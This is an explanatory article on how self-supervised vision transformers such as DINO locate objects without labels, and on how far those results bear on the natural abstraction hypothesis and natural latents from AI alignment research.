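# Label-free object discovery in vision transformers as evidence about natural abstractions

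## How objects are found in a vision transformer without labels

Label-free object discovery is the ability of some image networks to mark out the objects in a picture without having been given names, outlines or boxes for any objects during training. The best-known example is *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, without its labels. They then mapped how much weight the network's summary vector put on each part of a photograph. The region with the most weight tended to coincide with the foreground object, often up to its edges.

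Engineers care about finding objects without labels because outlines drawn by hand are expensive. Some AI alignment researchers care because it looks like an example of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners, including humans, converge on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. How good an example it is depends heavily on what the network computes and how researchers use those computations to identify objects.

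### Patches, tokens and attention

A ViT cuts an image into a grid of square patches that do not overlap. In ViT-S/16, a small model that Caron and colleagues used for many of their tests, the image is 224 pixels wide and each patch 16, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, the patch token. One more vector, the class token, joins the sequence. It stands for no patch and gathers information from all of them into a summary of the image. (The name is a leftover from supervised networks, which read the class label off this vector. Here it has no label attached.)

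The 197 tokens then pass through twelve blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes every token by itself. The attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

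where d is the length of the query and key vectors and m runs over all tokens. This is the softmax function: the exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of one token sum to 1. Token i then receives the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. A layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is an attention head; ViT-S has six per layer. Take the class token as i, lay its weights on the 196 patches back out on the grid, and you have the attention map of that head.

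Which patches get the high weights depends on the training objective, the quantity the network is trained to optimise. Four kinds of objective are common in this field. In supervised classification, the network predicts a label that a person chose for the image. In self-distillation, as in Caron and colleagues' DINO, a student network learns to match a slowly updated teacher on different crops of one image. Masked image modelling, as in MAE and BEiT, hides some patches and trains the network to fill them in, as pixels or as features. Image-text matching, as in CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. CLIP needs no hand-made category labels, but it is label-free only in a limited sense because captions often name objects.

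### One training step of DINO

The procedure cuts two large crops from a photograph, each typically covering more than half of the image, and several small crops that each cover less than half. It then randomly changes the crops' colours and sharpness. All the crops go through the student network, but only the two large ones go through the teacher, which has the same architecture with different weights. For each crop it receives, a network turns its class token into a list of 65,536 numbers, which a softmax converts into a probability distribution. The 65,536 slots behave like categories that nobody defined in advance.

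The loss adds up, over both large crops x and every other crop x′ of the same photograph,

H(P_teacher(x), P_student(x′)), with H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ

H is the cross-entropy, which falls as the student's distribution for one crop approaches the teacher's distribution for another. If a small crop shows a dog's ear and a large crop shows the dog in a garden, the student has to produce from the ear the distribution the teacher produces from the whole scene.

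Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, θ_teacher ← λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_student, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. When Caron and colleagues instead copied the student's weights into the teacher at each step, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent.

Both networks could reduce this loss without learning anything about the images by outputting the same distribution for every image. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent this. Centering subtracts a running mean of the teacher's past outputs, which stops any single slot from dominating but, on its own, pushes the output towards the uniform distribution. Sharpening counteracts that push by dividing the teacher's outputs by a small number (the temperature) before the softmax, which makes the distribution more peaked. If either operation is removed, training collapses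 to the same output for every image.

The loss is applied only to the class token, so the patch tokens have no target of their own, as Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. The object maps are surprising because training shapes the patch tokens only through the class token, which draws on them.

### Two ways to read an object out

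One method uses the attention map. It ranks the patches by the weight the class token gives them, then takes the smallest set that holds 60 percent of the total weight as the predicted object.

The other way doesn't use the class token. It compares one patch's vector a with the vector b of every other patch by cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Drawn on the grid, these similarities form the chosen patch's affinity map. Researchers usually use the last layer's keys as the vectors because keys locate objects better than queries or values do, according to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024). TokenCut, a popular method, computes the similarity of every pair of patches, treats the result as a graph, and splits the graph into two groups of mutually similar patches.

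A toy example shows both. An image has four patches, with a dog in the left column, its head above its body, and grass in the right column. The keys below are invented and have two numbers each. The class token's query is (1, 0.5), and the division by √d is left out to simplify the arithmetic.

| Patch | Key | Query · key | Attention weight | Cosine similarity to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (top left) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
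| Body (bottom left) | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Grass (top right) | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Grass (bottom right) | (−1, 2) | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The dog's head holds 52 percent of the attention, which is below the 60 percent threshold, so the mask also includes the body and covers the whole dog. The affinity map of the head gives the same grouping for any cut-off between 0.45 and 0.89.

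Researchers score a mask by intersection over union (IoU, also known as Jaccard similarity), which is the area in both the predicted and the true region divided by the area in at least one of them. The mask above scores 2/2 = 1. A threshold of 90 percent would also include the upper grass patch and lower the score to 2/3, while a threshold of 50 percent would leave only the head and lower it to 1/2. The score therefore depends on both the map and the threshold.

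### The 2021 scores and what became of them

Caron and colleagues scored ViT-S/16 models on the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, which are photographs with hand-drawn outlines, using each model's best attention head. A network with random weights scored 22.0 percent, a supervised one 27.3, and DINO 45.9. Supervised training apparently added about five points over no training.

The evaluation uses a little supervision, because choosing the best of the six heads requires the true outlines. The threshold is also unclear, because Caron and colleagues give 60 percent in their main text and 80 percent in an appendix for the same three figures. In the appendix, three other label-free methods on the same architecture score slightly above DINO: MoCo-v2 (46.3), BYOL (47.8) and SwAV (46.8). DINO trained without the small crops scores 45.1. Removing those crops lowered the score by less than one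 point, so the ear-to-dog comparison can explain only a little of the object discovery, even though what two crops of a photograph share is often the thing photographed.

*Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap at every block of larger models, again with the best head. In the last block, DINO scored 31.0 and DeiT-III, a supervised ViT, scored 17.0, consistent with the earlier result. But DeiT-III reached 43.8 at its best block, the eighth, while DINO's best was 39.2. So the supervised network's attention did pick out the object partway through, and later blocks degraded the map. The paper attributes this to the MLPs, which add fine-grained variation that does not follow object boundaries. *Teaching Matters* (2022) had already reported that supervised and CLIP models fall far behind in late layers but come closer in early and middle ones. These results support a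 narrower version of the 2021 claim, that the last layer of a ViT shows objects more readily after label-free training than after ordinary supervised training.

### Objects outside the class token

DINO's successor, DINOv2, used a much larger training set and added a patch-level loss, in which the student must also predict the teacher's features for hidden patches. DINOv3 then added Gram anchoring, a loss term meant to keep the patch vectors from deteriorating over very long training. Both are better than DINO on patch-level tasks when a small head is trained on top with labelled data.

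DINOv2 and DINOv3 do worse than DINO when objects are found from affinity maps. The usual measure is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which a box around the discovered region overlaps a true object box with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut with base-size models on the VOC 2007 images and got a CorLoc of 68.7 for DINO, 47.7 for DINOv2 and 42.5 for DINOv3.

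In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue that the class token is a poor place to look for objects, because it has to summarise the whole scene and so dilutes the object information in the relations between patches. For every head in every layer, they computed three patch-to-patch similarity maps, from the queries, the keys and the values, and averaged them. They then sorted the heads into five clusters by their averaged maps and kept the cluster with the most last-layer heads. Across 4,000 photographs, that cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10 and usually left out four of the twelve heads in the last layer. In an example photograph, two of those four heads missed parts of a man and the other two included much of the background.

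Replacing TokenCut's usual last-layer keys with the selected heads raised CorLoc by 3.6 to 12.4 points across three datasets and two models. For DINOv3 on VOC 2007, the score rose from 26.0 to 27.5 when Rawlekar and colleagues dropped the noisy last-layer heads, and to 30.8 when they added heads from earlier layers, so most of the gain came from outside the last layer. Their finding that the last layer is richest in object heads partly reflects their method, since they chose the cluster by that criterion, but the criterion does not account for the earlier-layer heads in the cluster. The method separates foreground from background but does not divide the foreground into individual objects.

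The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues re-ran the method on six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, CorLoc on VOC 2007 rose for three and fell for three, with changes ranging from −5.0 to +6.0. Their DINOv2 baselines were between 40.7 and 47.7, far above the 16.2 that Rawlekar and colleagues started from, so some of the original gain may come from a weak baseline. The maps of the heads themselves are stronger evidence that object information is spread over layers.

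Lin and colleagues have another explanation. They fed the models white noise, which contains no objects, and found that a few directions in the space of key vectors still formed smooth patterns across the image. On real photographs, 2 percent of the directions held 65 percent of the variance in the base-size DINOv3. Cosine similarity does not reduce the weight of high-variance directions, so these few determine which patches count as similar. Shrinking them, without any retraining, raised CorLoc to 65.4 for DINOv2 and 68.1 for DINOv3, almost level with DINO.

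### Probes, and the gap between decoding and use

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen network's vectors to test what can be read from them. Caron and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINO's ViT-S/16 features, and it classified 77.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Unlike the two maps, a probe needs labelled examples, but it can use them to learn which directions in the vectors help predict the label and ignore the rest.

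Suppose each patch of the toy image also has a third number, +4 in the top row and −4 in the bottom row, which encodes position and is unrelated to dogs. The similarity between the dog's head and body falls from 0.89 to −0.59, while the similarity between the head and the grass beside it rises from 0.45 to 0.88, so the affinity map now groups the head with the grass. A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 1 still sorts all four patches correctly. Real models behave similarly. Lin and colleagues' rescaling changed the CorLoc of the base-size DINOv3 by more than 25 points, but a linear segmentation head on the same model scored 51.7 on a standard scene dataset both before and after. A bad affinity map is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks object information, and a good probe score doesn't show how prominent that information is.

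Neither result shows whether the network uses this information. A probe might decode the time of day from the shadows in a photograph even if the network's output doesn't depend on the time of day. To test for use, researchers have to change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Affinity maps are especially weak evidence of use, because researchers make them by comparing keys with one another, while a ViT only multiplies queries by keys. Attention weights are part of the network's computation, but a large weight on a patch with a tiny value vector has little effect. Attention between two patches also doesn't mean that they belong to the same object. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) reports that DINO's patches attend to the foreground object even when they are in the background.

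The fine-tuning experiment of Wróbel and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the network uses object-focused attention. They adjusted only the MLPs and classification head of DeiT-III to suppress the fine-grained variation. Overlap in the last block rose from 17.0 to 40.2, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Accuracy stayed stable partly by design, because the fine-tuning penalised any departure from the original model's outputs. Even so, the network can evidently label images about equally well whether its final attention is on the object or scattered around it. Under adversarial attack, in which small pixel changes are chosen to force a mistake, accuracy improved by up to 23.7 points. That gain could have come from the better-placed attention or the smoother patch vectors, since the fine-tuning changed both.

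## The natural abstraction hypothesis and what it predicts for image models

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has been developing the natural abstraction hypothesis in online posts since 2020. By an abstraction he means a summary of some chunk of the world that keeps the information relevant far away from the chunk and drops the rest. In slides for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, Wentworth claims that people can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional (a few numbers are enough), that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners converge on approximately the same ones.

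*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an outside analysis of Wentworth's work, illustrates the argument for convergence with a cat chasing a mouse. The exact motion of the cat's fur is useless to the mouse because noise wipes out such small effects before they could reach it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would also matter to an animal with quite different goals. If most learners have to predict similar things, and only a few summaries help with that, most learners should end up with similar summaries.

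Alignment researchers care about the natural abstraction hypothesis because people's wishes concern things like trees and other people, not atoms. If AI systems form these concepts on their own, it should be easier to point a system at what people want. In an early post, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that deep learning, continuing on its current path, would produce aligned AI without any special technique. Part of his argument depends on whether a powerful learner trained without labels would learn human values.

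### The claims inside the hypothesis

Chan, Lang and Jenner split the hypothesis into smaller claims because people often accept an easy one and assume the harder ones follow. The right-hand column below applies their main claims to images and is not part of their analysis.

| Claim | Content | Counterpart in images |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Small, useful summaries of large systems exist | A few facts about objects predict much of a photograph |
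| Shared pool | Most learners draw on the same small pool of information | Networks with different training objectives group patches in similar ways |
| Discreteness | The pool consists of separate concepts with little in between | Networks agree on where an object stops |
| Learnability | A general learner can acquire any concept in the pool once it becomes relevant | A network quickly learns a kind of object it has not met before |
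| Human membership | Humans and machine-learning models both use the pool | The networks' groupings match human ones |
| Redundancy | The shared concepts are functions of information that many parts of a system carry | Many patches of an object carry information about the whole object |

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires abstractions to be discrete, which is easy to overlook. A learner observing a gear could track its rotation speed, its temperature, or any of infinitely many weighted sums of the two. The hypothesis holds only if learners avoid nearly all of these sums. In images, the equivalent of a weighted sum would be a grouping such as "the dog, its shadow and half the leash".

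The claims can also fail separately. Networks might all learn the same groupings, but ones that no person would use. Or one network might match human groupings while others do not. Agreement among models and agreement with people therefore need separate tests, and neither kind of agreement shows that someone inspecting a network could find the concept and rely on it.

### Natural latents and the translation theorem

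Only the last of Chan and colleagues' claims, redundancy, has a mathematical theory behind it. A latent variable is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain its observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent Λ over observations X₁, …, Xₙ natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i, for some functions f₁, …, fₙ

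Mediation means that once Λ is known, the parts carry no further information about each other. Redundancy means that any single part is enough to work out Λ. Approximate redundancy allows a small remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is entropy in bits.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. A thermometer in any one chunk gives the temperature of all of them, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in one chunk carry no information about those in another. They also illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bike, whose colour is redundant to the extent that you can tell it from any small patch of the bike.

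Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once for real objects. If we know only that a photograph shows a dog, a patch of ear and a patch of paw still carry information about each other, because both depend on the breed, the pose and the light. Adding breed, pose and light to the latent restores mediation, but redundancy then fails because the angle of the head can't be inferred from the paw alone. Wentworth and Lorell accept that many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity is always equal across the parts and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

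The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations X₁ and X₂. It rests on three assumptions:

- Both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- They split the observations into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's latent is. The exact case has a short proof. When Bob's latent is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument shows that it is a function of Alice's, so the two latents contain the same information.

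The assumption about probabilities matters at the step where f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree. Alice knows from her own model that they agree, and they also agree under Bob's model because the two models make the same predictions.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning it must also be a function of X₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

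The result still holds approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

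None of this guarantees that two image networks share their objects, because the theorem assumes that their predictions agree exactly. DINO doesn't assign probabilities to images. It assigns them only to its own slots, which have no predefined meaning and need not correspond to another network's slots. MAE predicts hidden pixels, but it gives one guess for each pixel, not a probability for every possible value. A person looking at a photograph does something different from both. The theorem's tolerance for error covers mediation and redundancy, but not differences between predictions.

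Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. Chan and colleagues had already objected in 2023 that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes its information. A message scrambled with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert still contains all the information, but a reader can't use it. Image networks show a mild form of this problem. DINOv3's affinity maps located objects badly even though a trained probe could decode the scene.

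### An invented example: patches with a hidden brightness

A natural latent is supposed to capture what the parts of a thing have in common. A small invented example shows how far this definition also determines which parts belong to the thing.

Suppose an object covers nine patches of an image and has a hidden brightness B. Each patch shows B plus its own random noise, with a standard deviation of 1. Given B, the patches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The best estimate of B is the average of the patches, and the average of n patches has a typical error of 1/√n. The error is 1/√9 ≈ 0.33 with all nine patches and 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 with one left out.

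So no single patch matters much. Wentworth's earlier posts on natural latents used this as the redundancy condition, which requires all the parts but one to give about the same information as all of them. B is close to a natural latent by this test.

If we place a second object beside the first, with nine patches of its own and an unrelated brightness C, we can take the pair (B, C) as the latent over all 18 patches. Given the pair, all the patches are independent. Leaving out a patch of the first object raises the error in B from 0.33 to 0.35 and doesn't change the error in C, so the pair passes the leave-one-out test just as B did. The test therefore can't show where one object ends, since a latent combining the brightnesses of a hundred objects would also pass.

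This is a concrete case of an objection from Chan and colleagues. They wrote that, as of 2023, the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once and did not cover separate concepts within it.

Requiring recovery from any single patch changes the answer. A patch of the second object contains no information about B, so the pair fails. B alone now does badly too, because estimating it from one patch gives an error of 1, three times the error from all nine. In bits, leaving out one patch loses ½ log₂(9/8) = 0.08, while keeping only one loses ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 (assuming nothing is known about B beforehand). *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post that adopts the stricter condition, shows the same pattern in a numerical test. For 24 normally distributed variables with a known latent, the leave-one-out error was 0.03 bits and the single-variable error was 2.14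 bits.

The strict test works better for coarse properties. If each object is either dark (brightness 0) or light (brightness 10), with the noise still at 1, a cut-off at 5 classifies the object from any one of its patches with an error rate below one in a million.

| Hidden quantity | All patches but one | Any single patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact brightness of one object | Passes: error 0.33 → 0.35 | Fails: error 0.33 → 1 |
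| Exact brightness of both objects | Passes: error 0.33 → 0.35 | Fails: no information about the other object |
| Light or dark, one object | Passes | Passes |
| Light or dark, both objects | Passes | Fails: the other object remains a coin flip |

In the light-or-dark version, each object's nine patches have a natural latent, but the 18 patches together do not. One could define an object as the largest set of patches with a natural latent, which would put the border in the right place here.

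But few real patches are this informative. A patch from a white dog's nose, for example, is black. When single parts are too noisy, the usual remedy is to merge them into two or three larger chunks, as *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* does with 500 die rolls at a time. But merging brings the problem back. If each of two chunks contains patches from both objects, either chunk reveals both brightnesses and the pair passes the strict test, but if the cut runs between the objects, the chunks share no information. So the result depends on the choice of chunks, and choosing them well requires knowing roughly where the objects are.

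Chan and colleagues raise the general version of this objection with two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. The particles carry redundant information when described by their two positions, since either position reveals which side both are on, but not when described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replies that physical influence is local, which makes nearby regions of space the preferred parts. That seems a reasonable answer for gears and gases, but it is weaker for photographs, where neighbouring patches may show a dog and a hill a kilometre behind it.

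Chan and colleagues point out that a gear's rotation is relevant a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so theorems about information at infinite distance miss most of the concepts people use. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds now cover finite systems. It is still an open question whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction, and the answer affects how to score an image network. If one network marks a coat and another marks the person wearing it, they might be using two concepts from the same pool or failing to converge, and the current hypothesis does not settle which.

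### What to expect from image networks

Applying natural latents to trained networks also requires a theorem showing that training leads learners to them. Chan and colleagues found no such theorem in 2023, and Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition instead. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest variable that mediates between them, and one that has to cope with losing individual inputs should tend to track what is redundant across them. A natural latent, where one exists, is both the smallest mediator and the redundant information, so either system should tend to learn it.

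Two common training objectives resemble mediation and redundancy. MAE is trained to predict hidden patches from visible ones, which rewards encoding whatever information the two sets share. DINO is trained to produce the same output for different crops of a photograph, which comes close to requiring redundancy across the crops. Neither loss enforces mediation or redundancy exactly. Still, if objects are the main thing that patches of an image have in common, both networks should learn to represent which patches belong to the same object, despite their different tasks.

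The hypothesis suggests that networks trained with different objectives, including supervised ones, should all encode which parts of an image belong to the same object, though perhaps not in the same layer or form. This should remain true when the training images or the architecture change. Networks should agree on objects' borders as well as their rough locations. Their groupings should also match human ones, including in difficult cases where people see a single object behind an obstacle or follow a contour across a gap.

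A regular pattern of failures would count against the hypothesis, but a single failure would not refute it, because the hypothesis concerns most learners and does not define the class of learners precisely. For instance, if object grouping appeared only in networks that compare image crops, the shared pool of abstractions would look much more like a product of cropping.

### Other reasons for networks to find objects

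At least four other explanations predict some of the same results. They can be true together, and they can be true alongside the hypothesis.

A network could match human judgements about objects because it has learned what photographers tend to frame. Photographs usually show an object whole, in focus and near the centre. ImageNet's images also came from searches for named categories, so human concepts shaped the training set even for networks that never received a label. Even if people photograph objects because objects are natural chunks of the world, a network trained on those photographs has not found the chunks independently. This explanation predicts weaker object grouping after training on images that nobody framed, such as continuous video from a head-mounted camera.

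Two large crops of a photograph usually both contain the main object and often differ in the background. Rewarding a network for giving them the same output pushes it towards the object, so DINO's focus on objects may come from the engineers' choice of crops. Caron and colleagues' finding that DINO barely needs its small crops doesn't rule this out, because the two large crops remained. MAE doesn't match crops, so if this explanation is right, objects should show up less clearly in MAE.

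Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so the shared architecture may lead any ViT to produce some smooth, object-sized blobs, whatever it has learned. The smooth patterns that Lin and colleagues obtained from white noise suggest that this can happen. Testing a ViT with random weights in the same way shows how much the architecture contributes before training, and testing a network without attention shows whether the effect depends on attention.

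A researcher who can choose among layers, heads, thresholds and measures will usually find a combination that looks good. Suppose the overlap scores of heads scatter around 25 percent with a standard deviation of 5, for reasons unrelated to objects. The best of six heads would score about 31 on average. The best of the 144 heads in a base-size ViT (twelve in each of twelve layers) would score about 38. That score would show only that some head overlaps with objects fairly well. Selection can also create a false contrast between models. The supervised DeiT-III looked far worse than DINO in the last block, but somewhat better when each network was scored at its best block. Fixing the layer and measure in advance, or choosing them on one set of images and scoring them on another, removes most of this freedom.

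### How much a result should count

A result supports the hypothesis only as far as the other explanations made it less likely. In the usual form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | other explanations only)

where "other explanations only" means that photographs, cropping, architecture and selection account for the objects and learners have no general tendency to converge. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hypothesis gives a 90 percent chance that a new self-distilled ViT will mark the central object in ImageNet photographs. The other explanations might give 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, and someone who started at even odds should move from 50 to 53 percent, however crisp the maps look. Now suppose that a network with another training objective and another architecture, trained on unframed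 video, finds the same objects at a layer chosen beforehand. If the hypothesis gives this a 60 percent chance and the other explanations 20, the ratio is 3 and the same person should move to 75 percent. The second result was less likely under the hypothesis than the first, and it is much better evidence.

The rule also shows why DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are not three independent observations. All three are ViTs that learn by matching a student to a teacher across crops, mostly using photographs that people took. Suppose that finding objects in the first DINO has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the hypothesis. Treating the generations as independent would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and raise even odds to 89 percent. But once objects have been found in the first network, they are likely to be found in its successors whatever the cause, because the successors inherit these features and others. If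 the chance of finding objects in each successor is then 95 percent under the hypothesis and 90 percent under the other explanations, each successor multiplies the ratio by only about 1.06. The total is about 2.2, which raises even odds to 69 percent, compared with 67 percent from the first network alone.

Disagreement within a model family can be more informative than agreement, because closely related models differ in few ways. When DINOv2 and DINOv3 did worse than DINO with the same object-finding method, the likely causes were limited to what had changed between generations, such as the training data, patch-level loss and model size. When related models agree, anything they have in common could be the cause. To separate these possible causes, researchers have to compare networks that have as little in common as possible.

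## Whether two patches belong to the same object: a probe across training objectives

Testing the hypothesis on networks with different training objectives requires a measure that works for all of them. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to estimate from the vectors of two patches whether the patches lie on the same object. The probe was right for 90.2 percent of pairs in DINOv2-Large but only 76.3 percent in MAE, where always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6 percent.

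In cognitive science, binding means grouping the features that belong to one object, so that someone who sees a red mug on a blue book doesn't report a blue mug. Some cognitive scientists doubted that ViTs could do this, partly because information passes through a ViT only once, with no feedback to refine an initial grouping.

### Why pairs of patches

A patch token is the smallest unit a ViT works with, so any grouping of patches into objects must be a relation between tokens. Tokens exchange information only through attention, which compares them two at a time. Li and colleagues therefore reasoned that a network that groups patches into objects should carry a signal, which they call IsSameObject, indicating whether each pair of patches belongs to the same object. Labelling pairs as "same" or "different" also has a consistent meaning across photographs, unlike a label such as "object 3".

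### Four kinds of probe

Each probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the formulas, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number into that range, with σ(0) = 0.5.

Linear: σ(w · x + w · y + b)

Diagonal quadratic: σ(Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ yᵢ + b)

Full quadratic: σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b), where W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped

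Pointwise: p · q, where p = softmax(W x + b) and q = softmax(W y + b)

The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, which can't solve the task even in principle. In the toy image of a dog on grass, the scores of head and body would have to add up to more than some threshold, and so would the scores of the two grass patches. Head plus upper grass and body plus lower grass would each have to stay below that threshold. The first two sums would then total more than twice the threshold, and the last two would total less. But both totals add the same four scores, so they must be equal, and no set of scores can meet all four conditions.

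The diagonal probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and weights each product. With the earlier toy keys and all weights equal to 1, the head and body score 4, the two grass patches score 4, and the other four pairs score 2 or less. Setting b to −3 then classifies all six pairs correctly.

The full quadratic probe can do the same when the useful information is mixed across entries. It measures both patches along a set of learned directions and then multiplies the results.

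A pointwise probe classifies each patch separately and then checks whether the categories match. Li and colleagues trained one version on object classes, such as "dog" or "chair". If it gives each of two patches a 95 percent chance of being dog and a 5 percent chance of being grass, the pair scores 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91, whether the patches come from one dog or two. Another version sorts patches into numbered slots for individual objects, and training matches slots to objects in whatever way fits each image best.

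### What the comparisons rule out

The test images come from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people outlined and named the objects. At the resolution used for DINOv2, an image has 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. Each round of training drew 64 patches at random from each image, which makes 2,016 pairs per image. The two patches are on the same object in 27.4 percent of pairs, about the share that dividing each image into three or four equal regions would give. Large regions such as walls and skies therefore probably supply many of the same-object pairs.

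From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the full quadratic probe outperformed the other probes. Li and colleagues infer from its lead over the linear probe that the network stores the signal in quadratic form, but that lead is weak evidence about this network because the linear probe would fail on any network. The lead over the diagonal probe is more informative because it suggests that the signal is spread over many entries of the vector. The full probe also has far more adjustable weights, which could account for some of its advantage.

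The full probe also beat the slot version of the pointwise probe. Li and colleagues suggest that forcing each patch into a discrete slot discards information. In the proceedings version of the experiment, the slot probe had only ten slots, which may have hurt its performance in crowded scenes.

The most important comparison is between the quadratic probe and the class probe. If a network encoded only object classes, a probe could separate dog from grass but not one dog from another, and the quadratic probe would be no more accurate than the class probe. The quadratic probe's higher accuracy shows that the patch vectors contain information besides class that helps tell whether two patches belong to the same object.

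That extra information could be location rather than object identity. Two nearby dog patches usually come from the same dog, so a probe that combined class with nearness would beat one that used class alone, even if the network didn't distinguish individual dogs. Singal (2026) tested for this in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, using a similar probe trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. In an early layer of DINOv3-Large, the probe's average estimate for two patches of the same large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50, which is undecided, when they were 22 or more apart.

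Singal found that class also affects the probe, which recognised two objects as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often when they belonged to the same class. The gap remained after matching pairs for distance or object size. A plain cosine-similarity rule had a gap of only about 5 to 6 points, so the trained probe relies on class more than the rule does.

Class and nearness may not fully explain the results of Li and colleagues' probe. In a photograph of overlapping deer, it separated the animals and joined disconnected regions of a single deer. A rule based on class and nearness would tend to merge the overlapping animals and split the disconnected regions, though one photograph can't show how often the probe avoids these errors.

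They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by similar surface in early layers and by individual vehicle in middle layers, then grouped all the cars together in late layers. In a simpler picture with only the two identical cars and the boat, scores between patches from different cars stayed near 0 before layer 12 and often reached 1 by the last layer.

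Identical cars are a hard case because only position can separate them. Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches with no position information would have the same query, key and value, so the attention layer would output the same vector for both. They found that a patch's position became harder to decode around layer 21, and they suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it.

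The probe did best on ADE20K at layer 18, after the two cars had begun to merge. A high overall score therefore doesn't require keeping identical objects apart. The cars also make it harder to say which grouping is the network's concept of an object, because its middle layers support grouping by individual car and its late layers support grouping by kind.

### Scores across training objectives

Li and colleagues repeated the test on seven networks, training a separate probe at each layer and reporting the best one. The third column below, calculated from their scores, gives the share of mistakes that the probe eliminates compared with always answering "different".

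| Network | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes removed (%) | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 51 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 54 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 59 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 42 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 38 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 14 | 0.13 |

In the proceedings, Li and colleagues report that a rule with a single learned threshold on the distance between two patches scores 77.2 percent, slightly above the MAE probe. They describe this as distance between patch embeddings, but also as a measure of dataset statistics, which would fit distance in the image better. So the MAE probe may have learned little more than that nearby patches tend to belong to the same object.

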